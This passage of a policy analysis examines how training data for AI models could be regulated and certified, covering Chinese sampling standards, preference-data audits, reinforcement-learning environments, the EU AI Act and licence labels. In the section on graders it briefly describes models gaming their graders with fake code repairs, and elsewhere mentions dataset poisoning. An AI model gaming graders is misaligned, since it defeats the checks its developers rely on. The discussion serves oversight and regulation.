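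On 6 December 2026, the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau warned companies that filing is an entry procedure and not proof of safety, according to Cailianshe's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026). The bureau added that if a company cannot show it carried out its own rules, those rules will not help it in an inspection and may count as evidence of mismanagement. This warning gives developers a good reason to keep the records that GB/T 45652 requires, but the records could still be false, and an inspector who mostly reads records may not notice.

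### Evidence of enforcement

A 2026 campaign is the clearest evidence that Chinese regulators act on training data. On 30 April, Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, would spend four months on AI abuses and examine the security of training datasets. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, a translation of the regulator's notice, lists the failings it targeted, including harmful content in training data, unauthorised use of text and images, poor coverage, and deliberate poisoning. The regulator also criticised open-source platforms that do not vet the datasets people upload.

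The regulator reported its first results on 6 July. According to Yicai's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), it had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content and taken down nine open-source datasets. The authorities in Zhejiang province had made companies correct problems, including some with the safety of their training text. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had added software to detect anomalies while it collected and processed data.

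The removal of the nine datasets shows that regulators will act against data directly. But the regulator did not name the datasets or explain what was wrong with them, and their removal does not show that anyone ran the 4,000-item sampling test. None of these reports describes a developer that failed the sampling tests.

Regulators seem to be paying more attention to datasets. In the first phase of the previous year's campaign, they dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content, but the summary in MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) mentions no action on datasets. Most enforcement still concerns paperwork and output, however. In Zhu and Lü's main example, a company had built a product on a filed model and wrongly assumed that it did not need to file or register anything itself. The second phase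 of the 2026 campaign dealt with AI-generated content. Yangcheng Pai's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) reports that regulators told leading chatbot companies to check how well they block material harmful to children.

CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654. In the introduction to its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), it points to "cutthroat competition" and how quickly Chinese companies release new models. It mentions the standard's detailed procedures for preventing personal information and copyrighted works from being used as training data without permission.

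The rule on personal information shows why this doubt is reasonable. An inspector draws at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and every item that contains personal information must have the person's consent or another legal basis. If one item in 1,000 contained personal information without either, the dataset would pass about 2% of the time. Many web pages contain names, so regulators must either interpret the legal exceptions generously or not use the test. The 96% test is much easier to enforce. At a minute per item, reading 4,000 items takes about 67 hours, which costs very little compared with training a model.

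### What 4,000 items can reveal

A dataset passes the hand check if no more than 160 of the 4,000 items are harmful. If a share *p* of the whole dataset is harmful and the sample is random, the chance of passing is:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{160} \binom{4000}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{4000-k}$$

If 5% of the dataset is harmful, the inspector should expect to find about 200 harmful items in the sample. That count typically varies by about 14 in either direction by chance, so a count of 160 or fewer is very unlikely.

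| Harmful share of the dataset | Expected harmful items in the sample | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 120 | over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 140 | about 96% |
| 4% | 160 | about 52% |
| 4.5% | 180 | about 7% |
| 5% | 200 | about 0.2% |

The test is therefore good at distinguishing a dataset that is 3% harmful from one that is 5% harmful. The best argument for inspecting data by sample is that it works almost equally well for a million documents or several billion, because the precision of a random sample depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the collection.

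A developer that assesses itself could still manipulate the test. If 4.5% of its data were harmful, drawing ten separate samples would give it roughly an even chance of at least one pass. It might also cut its documents into shorter pieces, because GB/T 45652 does not define an item. A web page with one harmful paragraph out of twenty counts as one harmful item if left whole, but as one harmful item and nineteen clean ones if split into paragraphs. An outside inspector who fixed the unit in advance and drew the sample only once would prevent both.

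Sampling is very poor at finding rare items. Suppose that one document in a million is harmful. The chance that a sample of 4,000 contains even one is:

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{4000} \approx 0.4\%$$

For a 95% chance of seeing one, the inspector would need to read about three million items. At a minute each, that would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens would make about 5.9 billion documents if each had 1,000 tokens. If one in a million were harmful, the collection would contain about 5,900 harmful documents. Even if all 4,000 items in the hand check are clean, the inspector can be 95% confident only that the harmful share is below about one in 1,300, which would allow up to about 4.4 million harmful documents in a collection of that size.

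The software scan checks far more documents. A random tenth of the same collection would contain about 590 of the 5,900 harmful documents. Even if there were only 22 in the collection, the scan would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. But the software also has to recognise the document as harmful. GB/T 45654 calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, but these need to cover only the 17 risks in the first two groups (political and social content, and discrimination). A page that described a dangerous laboratory procedure in ordinary scientific language might not contain any of the keywords. Classifiers should cover all 31 risks, but they can also miss material unlike their training examples.

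The scan is even less informative if the developer filtered the data with the same software. The filter will already have removed nearly everything the software can recognise, so the scan will find little, however much harmful material remains. If the inspector instead used a different classifier that caught 40% of harmful items and never flagged a clean one, it would flag only 2% of the items in a dataset that is 5% harmful, and the dataset would just pass. A classifier that wrongly flagged more than 2% of clean items would fail a perfect dataset. The 98% threshold means little unless the inspector has measured both kinds of error, for instance by having people check some of the items that the software passed and some that it flagged.

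Even if better software correctly identified all 590 harmful documents in the tenth of the collection it scanned, the dataset would still be more than 99.9999% clean and would pass easily. If the sample is random and the checkers are competent, China's tests can certify that a dataset is mostly free of the material on the official list, but not that it contains no document of a particular kind. A rule against a few especially dangerous documents would have to require searching the whole dataset for that material and removing every match.

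## Preference data, fine-tuning data and reinforcement learning

Preference data is small enough to search in full, but knowing what to search for is harder. A comparison between two answers can teach a model a bad habit even if it is lawful, polite and free of every officially listed harm.

### How one comparison changes a model

In a hypothetical preference record, someone asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets. In answer A, the chatbot says yes and suggests taking it with food. In answer B, it asks which tablets the person takes, because ibuprofen interferes with some of them. The annotator, whose job is to pick the better answer, chooses A because it is direct. The record contains the question, both answers and the choice.

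A developer trains a separate reward model on thousands of these records. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts it until the scores predict the annotators' choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here *x* is the question, $A \succ B$ means that the annotator prefers A to B, and *P* is the probability of that choice. $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$ are the scores for the two answers, and *e* is a constant, about 2.718. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, it is 50%, and if A's score is higher by 1, it is 73%. Suppose the annotator chose A, but the reward model first scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.9. The formula then gives that choice a probability of only 33%, so training raises A's score and lowers B's.

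The developer then trains the chatbot itself with reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If many annotators preferred direct answers, the chatbot may learn to reassure people without asking about their tablets. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs.

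The formula uses one score per answer for all annotators. If 60% of annotators strongly prefer direct answers and 40% strongly prefer cautious ones, the best-fitting score for the direct answer is about 0.4 higher than the score for the cautious one. The difference would be the same if every annotator were nearly indifferent and chose the direct answer 60% of the time. The scores therefore don't show whether annotators strongly disagree or have only weak preferences.

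### Why a small dataset can matter so much

According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers rely on preference data because they cannot write down precisely what people want from an answer. A pretrained model can answer in many ways, like a doctor or like an internet troll, and preference data helps determine which of these users get. This takes little data. *Preference Data on a Budget* (Pan, 2026) puts the preference data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, at 33,000 pairs.

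*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing a small number of records can make a difference. The researchers trained a small reward model on votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. On the safety part of a benchmark, the model chose correctly 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers then reversed the labels on 1,000 pairs in which one answer refused a request and the other typically complied with something harmful. After retraining, the safety score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other skills. They did not test a chatbot trained with the reward model, but it is reasonable to infer that the change would affect a chatbot's behavior too.

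Preference data is also much easier to inspect. At a minute per pair, reading all 259,922 pairs in Olmo's preference set would take about 4,300 hours, or a month's work for 26 people. Software is faster. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) scored all 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, using 9.7 hours of graphics processor time. Shen, Sharma and Qin observe in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that developers often reuse a few public preference datasets, so auditing those few could benefit many models.

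### What audits have found

Movva and colleagues also audited seven public datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. For each pair of answers, they converted both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks these differences into a few recognisable features. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers dropped descriptions that did not fit new pairs. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

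| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
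| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Developers often mix preference datasets, even though HH-RLHF and LMArena, for example, reward opposite behaviour when someone asks for something harmful. Annotators seem to have disliked the topic of sustainability mainly because it was irrelevant to the questions. Political opposition is a less likely explanation, because three quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic where it is relevant.

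These features captured only about two thirds of what a conventional reward model could predict about people's choices, and the audit left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. Movva and colleagues also point out that a dataset can only measure preferences about things that differ between the two answers. If both answers always express secular values, for example, nobody can learn from the votes whether annotators would have preferred religious ones.

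Song and colleagues searched HH-RLHF for wrong labels. For each record, they found its neighbours, the 15 other records with the most similar questions. They then measured how much the probability a language model gave to the recorded choice changed when the model was shown a neighbour first. An unusual change suggested that the record conflicted with its neighbours. They flagged about 8,500 records and had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare each with the neighbour that contradicted it most. Gemini faulted 32.4% of the flagged records, against 14.9% of records chosen at random. In some of the bad records, annotators had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal.

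It is unclear how many of these labels are wrong. In a smaller audit of HH-RLHF's test data, Gemini confirmed 191 errors, but only 38 remained when Song and colleagues required two other models to agree. Repairing the training data raised test accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

Annotators contradict themselves as well as each other. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one annotator in the PRISM dataset rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one annotator rated a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. When an annotator rated two prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

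When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent annotators were about 13 points more lenient on average. The scale may explain part of this difference, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Removing inconsistent annotators could reduce noise, but it could also exclude people who sincerely think that fewer things are harmful.

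An auditor can determine whose values a dataset represents only if someone recorded who the annotators were. PRISM includes demographic and cultural details about its annotators, according to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), whereas UltraFeedback uses judgments by AI models. Community Alignment identifies each annotator by a code, which let Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its annotators preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, contrary to the strong majority preference. Ghafouri and colleagues note that most widely used datasets don't include the repeated questions that would show whether an annotator is consistent.

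### China's rules for fine-tuning and annotation

Section 6 of GB/T 45652, the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard on training data, applies the pretraining rules to fine-tuning data and adds several more. A developer must check that the data suits the aim of the training and look for factual errors and inappropriate wording. A developer that refines the data in several rounds must record and publish when it made each version and what it changed. For data that an AI service generated, it must record the provider, the version, the date and an identifier, and assess the risk that the model will learn invented facts from the data.

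An inspector verifies most of this by checking at least 10% of the collection records. The inspector confirms that a version history exists, but not that the developer published it. The standard also recommends checking for data that conflicts with human values or ethics, but inspectors treat this check as optional. Developers must use data that fits those values when they align a model, but inspectors check this by reading policies and records. The standard does not define human values, and a dataset that consistently rewards overconfidence could pass.

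A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674, 2025), covers the people who produce the labels and explicitly includes preference data. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Annotators must take training and pass an exam before they start, and again at intervals or when the rules change significantly. A labeller makes the first judgment, a reviewer checks it, an arbitrator settles disagreements, and a supervisor spot-checks the others. No one may both label and review the same task.

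People who did not work on a batch then check a random sample of it, sometimes after software has screened it. A reviewer must approve every safety example, and if more than 5% of these fail verification, the organiser must discard the batch. The log of corrections must show who made the original label, who changed it, and when. The standard recommends at least 200 safety examples for each risk listed in GB/T 45654, including the political risks.

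The two standards treat unsafe answers in preference data differently. Preference data often needs a bad answer for the model to learn to avoid, and GB/T 45674 gives examples, such as one that offers links to pirated software. It bans risky content only from the preferred answer. Under GB/T 45652, however, a sample of filtered fine-tuning data should contain no known safety risks, with no exception for rejected answers, so a sensible safety dataset would fail the standard if it were read literally.

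GB/T 45674 should reduce careless labelling, and its records would help an auditor. It handles disagreement between annotators less well, because the arbitrator's ruling becomes the label and the standard does not require information about annotators' backgrounds. Training all annotators to apply the same rules can make labels consistent without making them representative.

### What a certificate would have to state

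A certificate saying only that people had reviewed a preference dataset would reveal little about what a model will learn from it. Based on the problems the audits found, it should state:

- the exact version, the instructions to annotators, and which models wrote the answers;
- whether people or models made the choices, how many people took part, and their relevant backgrounds;
- how often annotators disagreed, and how often they gave the same verdict when they saw an item again;
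- the estimated rate of label errors, who judged them, and how often the judges agreed;
- which features of an answer the data most strongly rewards, and which important ones it cannot measure.

Repeated items should be spread over time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that annotators' standards drift and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether labels also change with an annotator's state during the work.

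A certifier could check nearly all of these facts, but a pass mark would be much harder to justify. HH-RLHF would fail a 5% limit on label errors if Gemini were the only judge, but might pass if several judges had to agree. No measurement can show that the annotators had the right values either, so a regulator that wants a pass mark on values has to decide whose values count. Since datasets can reward opposite things, a regulator could learn little about a mixture of two datasets from their separate certificates, and the developer would need another certificate for the mixture it uses.

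### Training without a fixed dataset

The hardest objection to regulating datasets separately is that much current training has no fixed dataset to certify. For example, a developer may give a model a broken program and a set of tests. The model writes 16 repairs, a grading program runs the tests on each, and training makes the successful repairs more likely. The repairs are training data, but they do not exist until training is under way, and a second run would produce different ones. An inspector therefore cannot approve them before the developer pays for training, although such early approval was one of the main attractions of regulating data.

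This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is now standard for improving reasoning, according to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). Its share of training varies widely between models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, used 3.75% as much computing power as pretraining. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that the coding company Cursor used more computing power on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model.

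*An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Barber and Denain) cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments, the simulated workplaces in which models practise tasks. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, a large data supplier, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributes 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models, all built on the same base model, GPT-4o, to reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

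These figures can't be combined into an industry-wide share, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of influence, because much of it is used to generate attempts at tasks rather than to learn from them. Still, a regulator who inspected only fixed datasets would miss an important part of how developers train their best models.

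The objection is weaker for a model's conduct than for its skills. According to RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, developers use preferences when there is no right answer. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether a chatbot reassures patients too readily. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human feedback may become less central, but argue that preference data remains central to safety training and personalisation.

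### Inspecting tasks, graders and logs

Regulators could inspect the environment instead. AI Engineer, a conference for developers, describes an environment as tasks, rewards and a harness (the software in which the model works). The tasks may come from a stored dataset or from a live stream of users' requests. An inspector can treat a stored set like any other dataset. For example, Hugging Face's *Environments* lists a public collection of 10,000 tasks, so a 4,000-item sample of the kind China requires would cover 40% of it. With a live stream, the inspector can check the source and the filters in advance, but not the tasks.

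The grader matters as much as the tasks, because it determines what the model gets rewarded for. *The Training Grounds* (2026) lists several types, including programs that look for an exact answer, programs that run code, and language models that act as judges. An inspector can read a grading program and test it with attempts that cheat, such as a "repair" that detects the tests and prints the expected results. This check would be valuable because Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies, found that models gaming their graders was a top concern.

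If the grader is a language model, the inspector has to test how it grades, so the dataset check becomes a model-level evaluation. Preference data may be involved too, since a developer can train the grader on it.

Training logs could show what the model learned from. GB/T 45652 already requires developers to separate and label each batch of training data so that they can trace its contents. A regulator could extend this requirement to logging every attempt the model makes in training, its score and the version of the grader that scored it. The Chinese rule on AI-generated data probably doesn't require this already, because it covers output from AI services. The standard defines these as services for the public, which excludes a model still in training.

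With 10,000 tasks, 16 attempts at each and ten passes through the set, a developer would record 1.6 million attempts, a large but manageable log. A random sample could show how often the grader rewarded cheating, although finding a rare trick would require searching every attempt. The developer writes the logs, so they could be false, but the inspector can check them by running the grader again on a sample. A grading program should normally give the same score twice, so a mismatch would suggest a false log or an unrecorded change to the grader. A mismatch would be much weaker evidence if the grader were a language model, which may score the same attempt differently each time.

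## Certificates and quality labels for datasets

A certificate lets someone who has not examined a dataset rely on someone who has. This could help buyers, who often cannot examine data before paying for it. How far they should rely on the certificate depends on what the certifier examined.

A certifier of a dataset inspects the files and measures problems such as errors and gaps, so the certificate applies only to the version inspected. A certifier of a process examines how an organisation collects, labels and corrects data. That certificate can cover future datasets, but it does not guarantee that each one is good. A certifier can also approve a model based on its training data, for instance because the developer had permission to use all of it, without considering how the model behaves.

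### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act sets the most detailed legal test of data quality, and it applies to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The data used to train, validate and test such a system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, all in view of the system's purpose. The developer must also look for biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them.

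Suppose a company trains CV-sorting software on ten years of its own hiring decisions. The data is relevant, but it may not be representative if nearly all past applicants were men and the software will also rank women. Wrong job titles would be errors. If managers used to reject good female candidates, the dataset would be biased even if every record were accurate, which is why Article 10 treats errors and bias separately.

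Checking for bias often requires sensitive information. A developer cannot tell whether a dataset underrepresents an ethnic group without knowing people's ethnicity, and data protection law restricts the use of that information. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, extends an existing exception to more developers and users of AI, under strict safeguards. The exception applies before the Article 10 duties do, so that developers can prepare.

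The same regulation delays those duties. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026. One reason is that CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are late in drafting technical standards, including one on dataset quality and governance and another on bias. Once the EU formally adopts a standard, regulators will presume that a company following it meets the matching part of the Act. Until then, there is no agreed way to tell whether a dataset is "sufficiently representative".

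Under the EU AI Act, the developers of most high-risk systems, including CV sorters, assess their own compliance, and no outsider has to examine the dataset. Some biometric systems do need an outside certifier, called a notified body, which can get full access to the training data where necessary. If the data doesn't meet the requirements, the developer must retrain the system before applying again. A certificate for one of these systems lasts at most four years, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the rules.

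Retraining is a serious consequence, so developers have a reason to check their data early. But the certificate covers the AI system, so a company that only sells datasets cannot get an Article 10 certificate for them. The article would not apply to the same hiring records at all if someone used them for a purpose that is not high-risk.

### The ISO series and South Korea's certificate

Companies that want a general standard for data quality can use ISO/IEC 5259, an international series on data for analytics and machine learning. One part defines measures of quality, including accuracy, completeness, balance and representativeness. Another sets requirements for managing data quality, which a certifier could check an organisation against. The series has no universal pass marks for its measures, so two companies could both follow it and accept very different error rates.

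ISO writes standards and leaves certification to other bodies. Nobody seems to publish a count of ISO/IEC 5259 certificates, so it is hard to tell whether the series has changed how developers treat their data.

South Korea has gone further by writing data certificates into law. Its Framework Act on the Promotion of Data Industry and Data Utilization, in force since April 2022, allows the government to designate certifying institutions. When the scheme opened in April 2023, Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Launches Full-Scale Data Quality Certification System* reported that certifiers would inspect data for errors and assess how the holder manages it, using criteria such as accuracy and consistency. The ministry hoped that certificates would encourage companies to trade data. The law covers data in general, and none of the criteria are specific to training AI.

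Uptake is unclear. MLex's *South Korea publishes guidelines on data-quality certification processes* (2025) reports that the ministry and the Korea Data Agency issued guidance in February 2025 to help companies understand the process and apply. In October 2026 the agency's head, Yang Jae-soo, told parliament that it was supporting companies that seek certification. Yang gave figures for some other programmes, such as more than 18 applicants for every place in a scheme that supplies companies with data, but ZDNet Korea did not report how many certificates had been issued. The government is still promoting the certificate three years after its launch, so buyers probably do not routinely insist on certified data.

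Korea's experience also shows why certificates need an expiry date. Lee (2026), in *AI허브 공개 데이터 150종, 개인정보 다시 들여다본다*, reports that the government is re-examining 150 public datasets on AI Hub, its platform for training data, in case they still contain personal information. All 150 had already been checked once to remove it. A second check can be worthwhile even if the files haven't changed, because the inspector may have missed something or may now have better tools.

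Process certification has also failed in practice. Korea certifies companies' systems for managing information security and personal data, using criteria based on international standards. The law firm Shin & Kim's *정부, 유출사고 예방 위해 ISMS·ISMS-P 인증제도 전면 개편* (2026) describes a government plan to overhaul this scheme after a series of security incidents at certified companies. The plan calls for tougher audits, closer monitoring after certification and more expert auditors. Bias in a dataset is harder to notice than a security incident, so a company with a certified data process could produce biased datasets for years without being detected.

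### Fairly Trained

The best-known certificate for AI training data covers permission to use the data, not its quality. Fairly Trained, a non-profit organisation that launched its scheme in 2024, certifies generative models whose developers had a licence for any copyrighted work they used. It refuses developers that rely on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

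Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires that all training data belong to the developer, be in the public domain worldwide, carry a suitable open licence, or come under a contract with someone entitled to license it for training. The same conditions apply to any outside model that the developer builds on and to any model that generated synthetic data for it. Otherwise, a developer could train on the output of a model trained on scraped books and still qualify. The developer must also investigate its suppliers' rights and keep records of the data used in each training run.

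Fairly Trained decides whether to certify a developer from a written submission, and may ask for more information. It reassesses each certificate every year. A developer whose practices change so that it no longer qualifies is supposed to report this and lose the certificate. Fairly Trained can also withdraw a certificate if new information emerges. The largest companies pay $500 to apply and $6,000 a year. That would not pay for much inspection of the files, so the certificate depends heavily on the developer's honesty. Proving from the outside that a model was trained only on the declared data is a separate technical problem.

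Many products combine several models. An image generator, for example, may use one model to interpret the user's words and two others to produce the picture, each trained on different data. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* explains that a company can have a single model in a product certified if it tells users which parts of the product the certificate does not cover. Two music companies, Jen and Kits AI, were the first to receive the new badge for individual models.

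Fairly Trained's certification scheme is small. It started with nine companies and added five more in *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters*, among them the makers of KL3M, its first certified language model. Jen and Kits AI bring the total to 16. The current list of certified companies and models has 13 entries, and all but KL3M work with music, voices or other sound. Jen and Kits AI are missing, and so is any image generator, although the original nine included at least one. Fairly Trained doesn't explain these absences on the list. A company may have failed its annual review, stopped paying or changed its business.

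None of the largest AI developers is on the list, since a developer that trains on scraped web pages and claims fair use cannot qualify. The certificate can help a customer choose between music generators, but so far it provides almost no information about the models most people use.

### Labels that nobody checks

Most datasets have only a label that the publisher wrote, not a certificate. The Data Provenance Standards, from a business group called the Data & Trust Alliance, give companies a common format for such labels. The dataset's holder records where the data came from, how and when it was produced, and what uses are allowed. A common format makes gaps easier to spot and lets software compare datasets. But it does not provide for anyone to check the entries, so a correctly formatted label can still contain false information.

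Publishers on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing models and datasets, can label their files with a licence by declaring it in the description. Many choose a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache-2.0, which allows almost any reuse as long as people who pass the material on keep the licence text and copyright notice with it.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked whether the publishers had included these documents. They traced 124,278 supply chains, each leading from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application on GitHub, a software-sharing platform. In 28,724 chains, the dataset, model and application all had permissive labels. These chains contained only 1,015 different datasets, because popular datasets appear in many chains. The researchers then used software to search the likely files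 for at least 90% of the standard licence text and for a copyright notice.

| Item with a permissive label | Number | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Of the 1,015 datasets, 979 (96.5%) lacked the full licence text, including HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used preference dataset. Well-known publishers did no better than others. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations, seven had both documents. The software may have missed text in files with unusual names, but a check against full scans suggests that it found about 94% of the text, so including the rest would hardly change the result.

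The audit measures missing paperwork, so it does not show that 96.5% of the labels are false. When Anthropic puts an MIT label on its own dataset, it presumably intends to let people reuse it. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the permission is legally ambiguous without the licence text, though they say they are not lawyers. The missing paperwork would be easy to fix, for example if Hugging Face refused a permissive label until the publisher had uploaded the licence file.

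A false label is a more serious problem. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated labelled with an MIT licence that its publisher had no right to grant. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for less blatant cases, which they call licence laundering. Either a dataset has no declared licence but a model trained on it has a definite one, or the dataset's restrictions disappear from the labels further down the chain.

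The language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is labelled with the Apache-2.0 licence, and 1,656 applications in the study use it. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no declared licence and three have share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts the material to pass on the same terms. A developer who reads only the model's label would not know about the missing or share-alike licences.

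Of the 232,270 chains in the study, 62.3% had at least one item with no clear licence. Among the 87,639 chains in which every item had a clear licence, 37.5% lost some category of licence along the way. Share-alike terms reached the application in 739 of 15,678 chains (4.7%), compared with 95.1% for permissive terms. The wukong100m dataset forbids commercial use and adapted versions, but none of the 89 models trained on it kept those restrictions in their labels.

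These percentages need some care:

- They count chains, so a single popular dataset can affect thousands of them. They are not the share of datasets with bad labels.
- Permissive terms partly survive by coincidence. Most developers give their own software a permissive licence anyway, and the label then matches the dataset's whether or not anyone looked.
- A missing restriction is not necessarily a breach. The study compares labels, and courts have not settled when a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it.
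- The category for unclear licences includes labels such as "other", some of which may stand for real licences with unusual terms.

The largest limitation is that only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face, or 136,890 of about 1.9 million, list their training datasets in the field meant for them. Both studies could trace only models in that group. Developers who disclose their data may be more careful than the rest, which would mean the studies understate the problem, but Jewitt and colleagues rightly say the bias could go either way. For the other 93%, an outsider usually cannot even tell which datasets' labels to check.

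In the same study, a tenth of the datasets without a clear licence accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model was given a definite licence although its dataset had no clear one. ImageNet-1K, a standard image dataset with no declared licence, was used to train 243 models. Investigating the rights behind a few dozen heavily used datasets would therefore do much more good than requiring every small publisher to buy a certificate. It would also help Fairly Trained, which accepts openly licensed data and so has to check whether the licensor had the right to grant the licence.

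### Whether data can be good in general

One objection to quality certificates, even honest ones, is that data is good or bad only for a particular use. The insecure code that led GPT-4o to give malicious advice would be excellent training data for a program that finds security flaws. A legal adviser needs the corrected text of an EU directive, while a historian studying what officials first published needs the version with the original errors. Article 10 reflects this by basing its data standards on a system's purpose. But a general-purpose AI model has no single purpose, and someone who sells a dataset may not know what the buyer will do with it.

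A certifier can verify facts about a dataset and leave buyers to judge whether it suits their purpose. The dataset's version, sources, licences, languages, share of duplicates and rate of annotator disagreement are the same for every buyer. The quality label planned for the European Health Data Space, the EU's system for sharing health records, could work this way. When the use is known, the certificate can name it. For example, a certifier can test the claim "suitable for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays of adults", and a children's hospital would know to look for another dataset.

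Certificates work when a dataset has a known use or when they list facts about it, but a single quality grade does not work for a huge collection of web text. A regulator can still set minimum conditions for such a collection, as China does with its limit on harmful material, but meeting them does not make the collection suitable for any particular use.

### Consent to training and control of the model

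*Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* raises a different objection, which applies mainly to certificates of consent. It distinguishes control over where creative work is stored, the terms on which it circulates, and the models that learn from it. Artists have made progress on storage and circulation. In the TRANSFER Data Trust, for example, a cooperative that artists formed after a gallery closed in 2023, each studio keeps its own archive. Members can withdraw their work from the archive, but they cannot withdraw it from a model that has already learned from it.

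A certificate of consent confirms that contributors agreed to training, but the model's owner can still adapt, sell or withdraw the model without asking them. The Serpentine's choirs are in this position. Creative Commons, which writes free public licences, has proposed signals that would let creators ask for any model trained on their work to be released openly, though developers would be free to ignore these signals.

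Fairly Trained has a partial answer, because creators can ask for other terms once a developer needs their consent. A choir could refuse to take part unless the contract limited who may adapt the model, or required the model's owner to delete it after the exhibition. A certifier could check that the contract contained these terms, and check at the annual review whether the owner had kept to them. The certificate would then cover some of the control over the model that consent alone does not give creators.

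This should work best for a group like the choirs, whose recordings a developer cannot easily replace. It offers much less to a musician whose record company licenses a whole catalogue, because Fairly Trained accepts the company's consent as enough. Public licences are weaker still, because even the labels stating their restrictions are seldom kept. Certifiers could at least state which rights, if any, the contributors keep over the trained model. Otherwise, a buyer who sees that a model was trained with consent may assume that the people who consented still have some say in it.

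## Controlled access to dangerous data

The holder of a certified dataset can still sell it or give it to anyone. Some researchers want governments to control who can access a small share of biological data.

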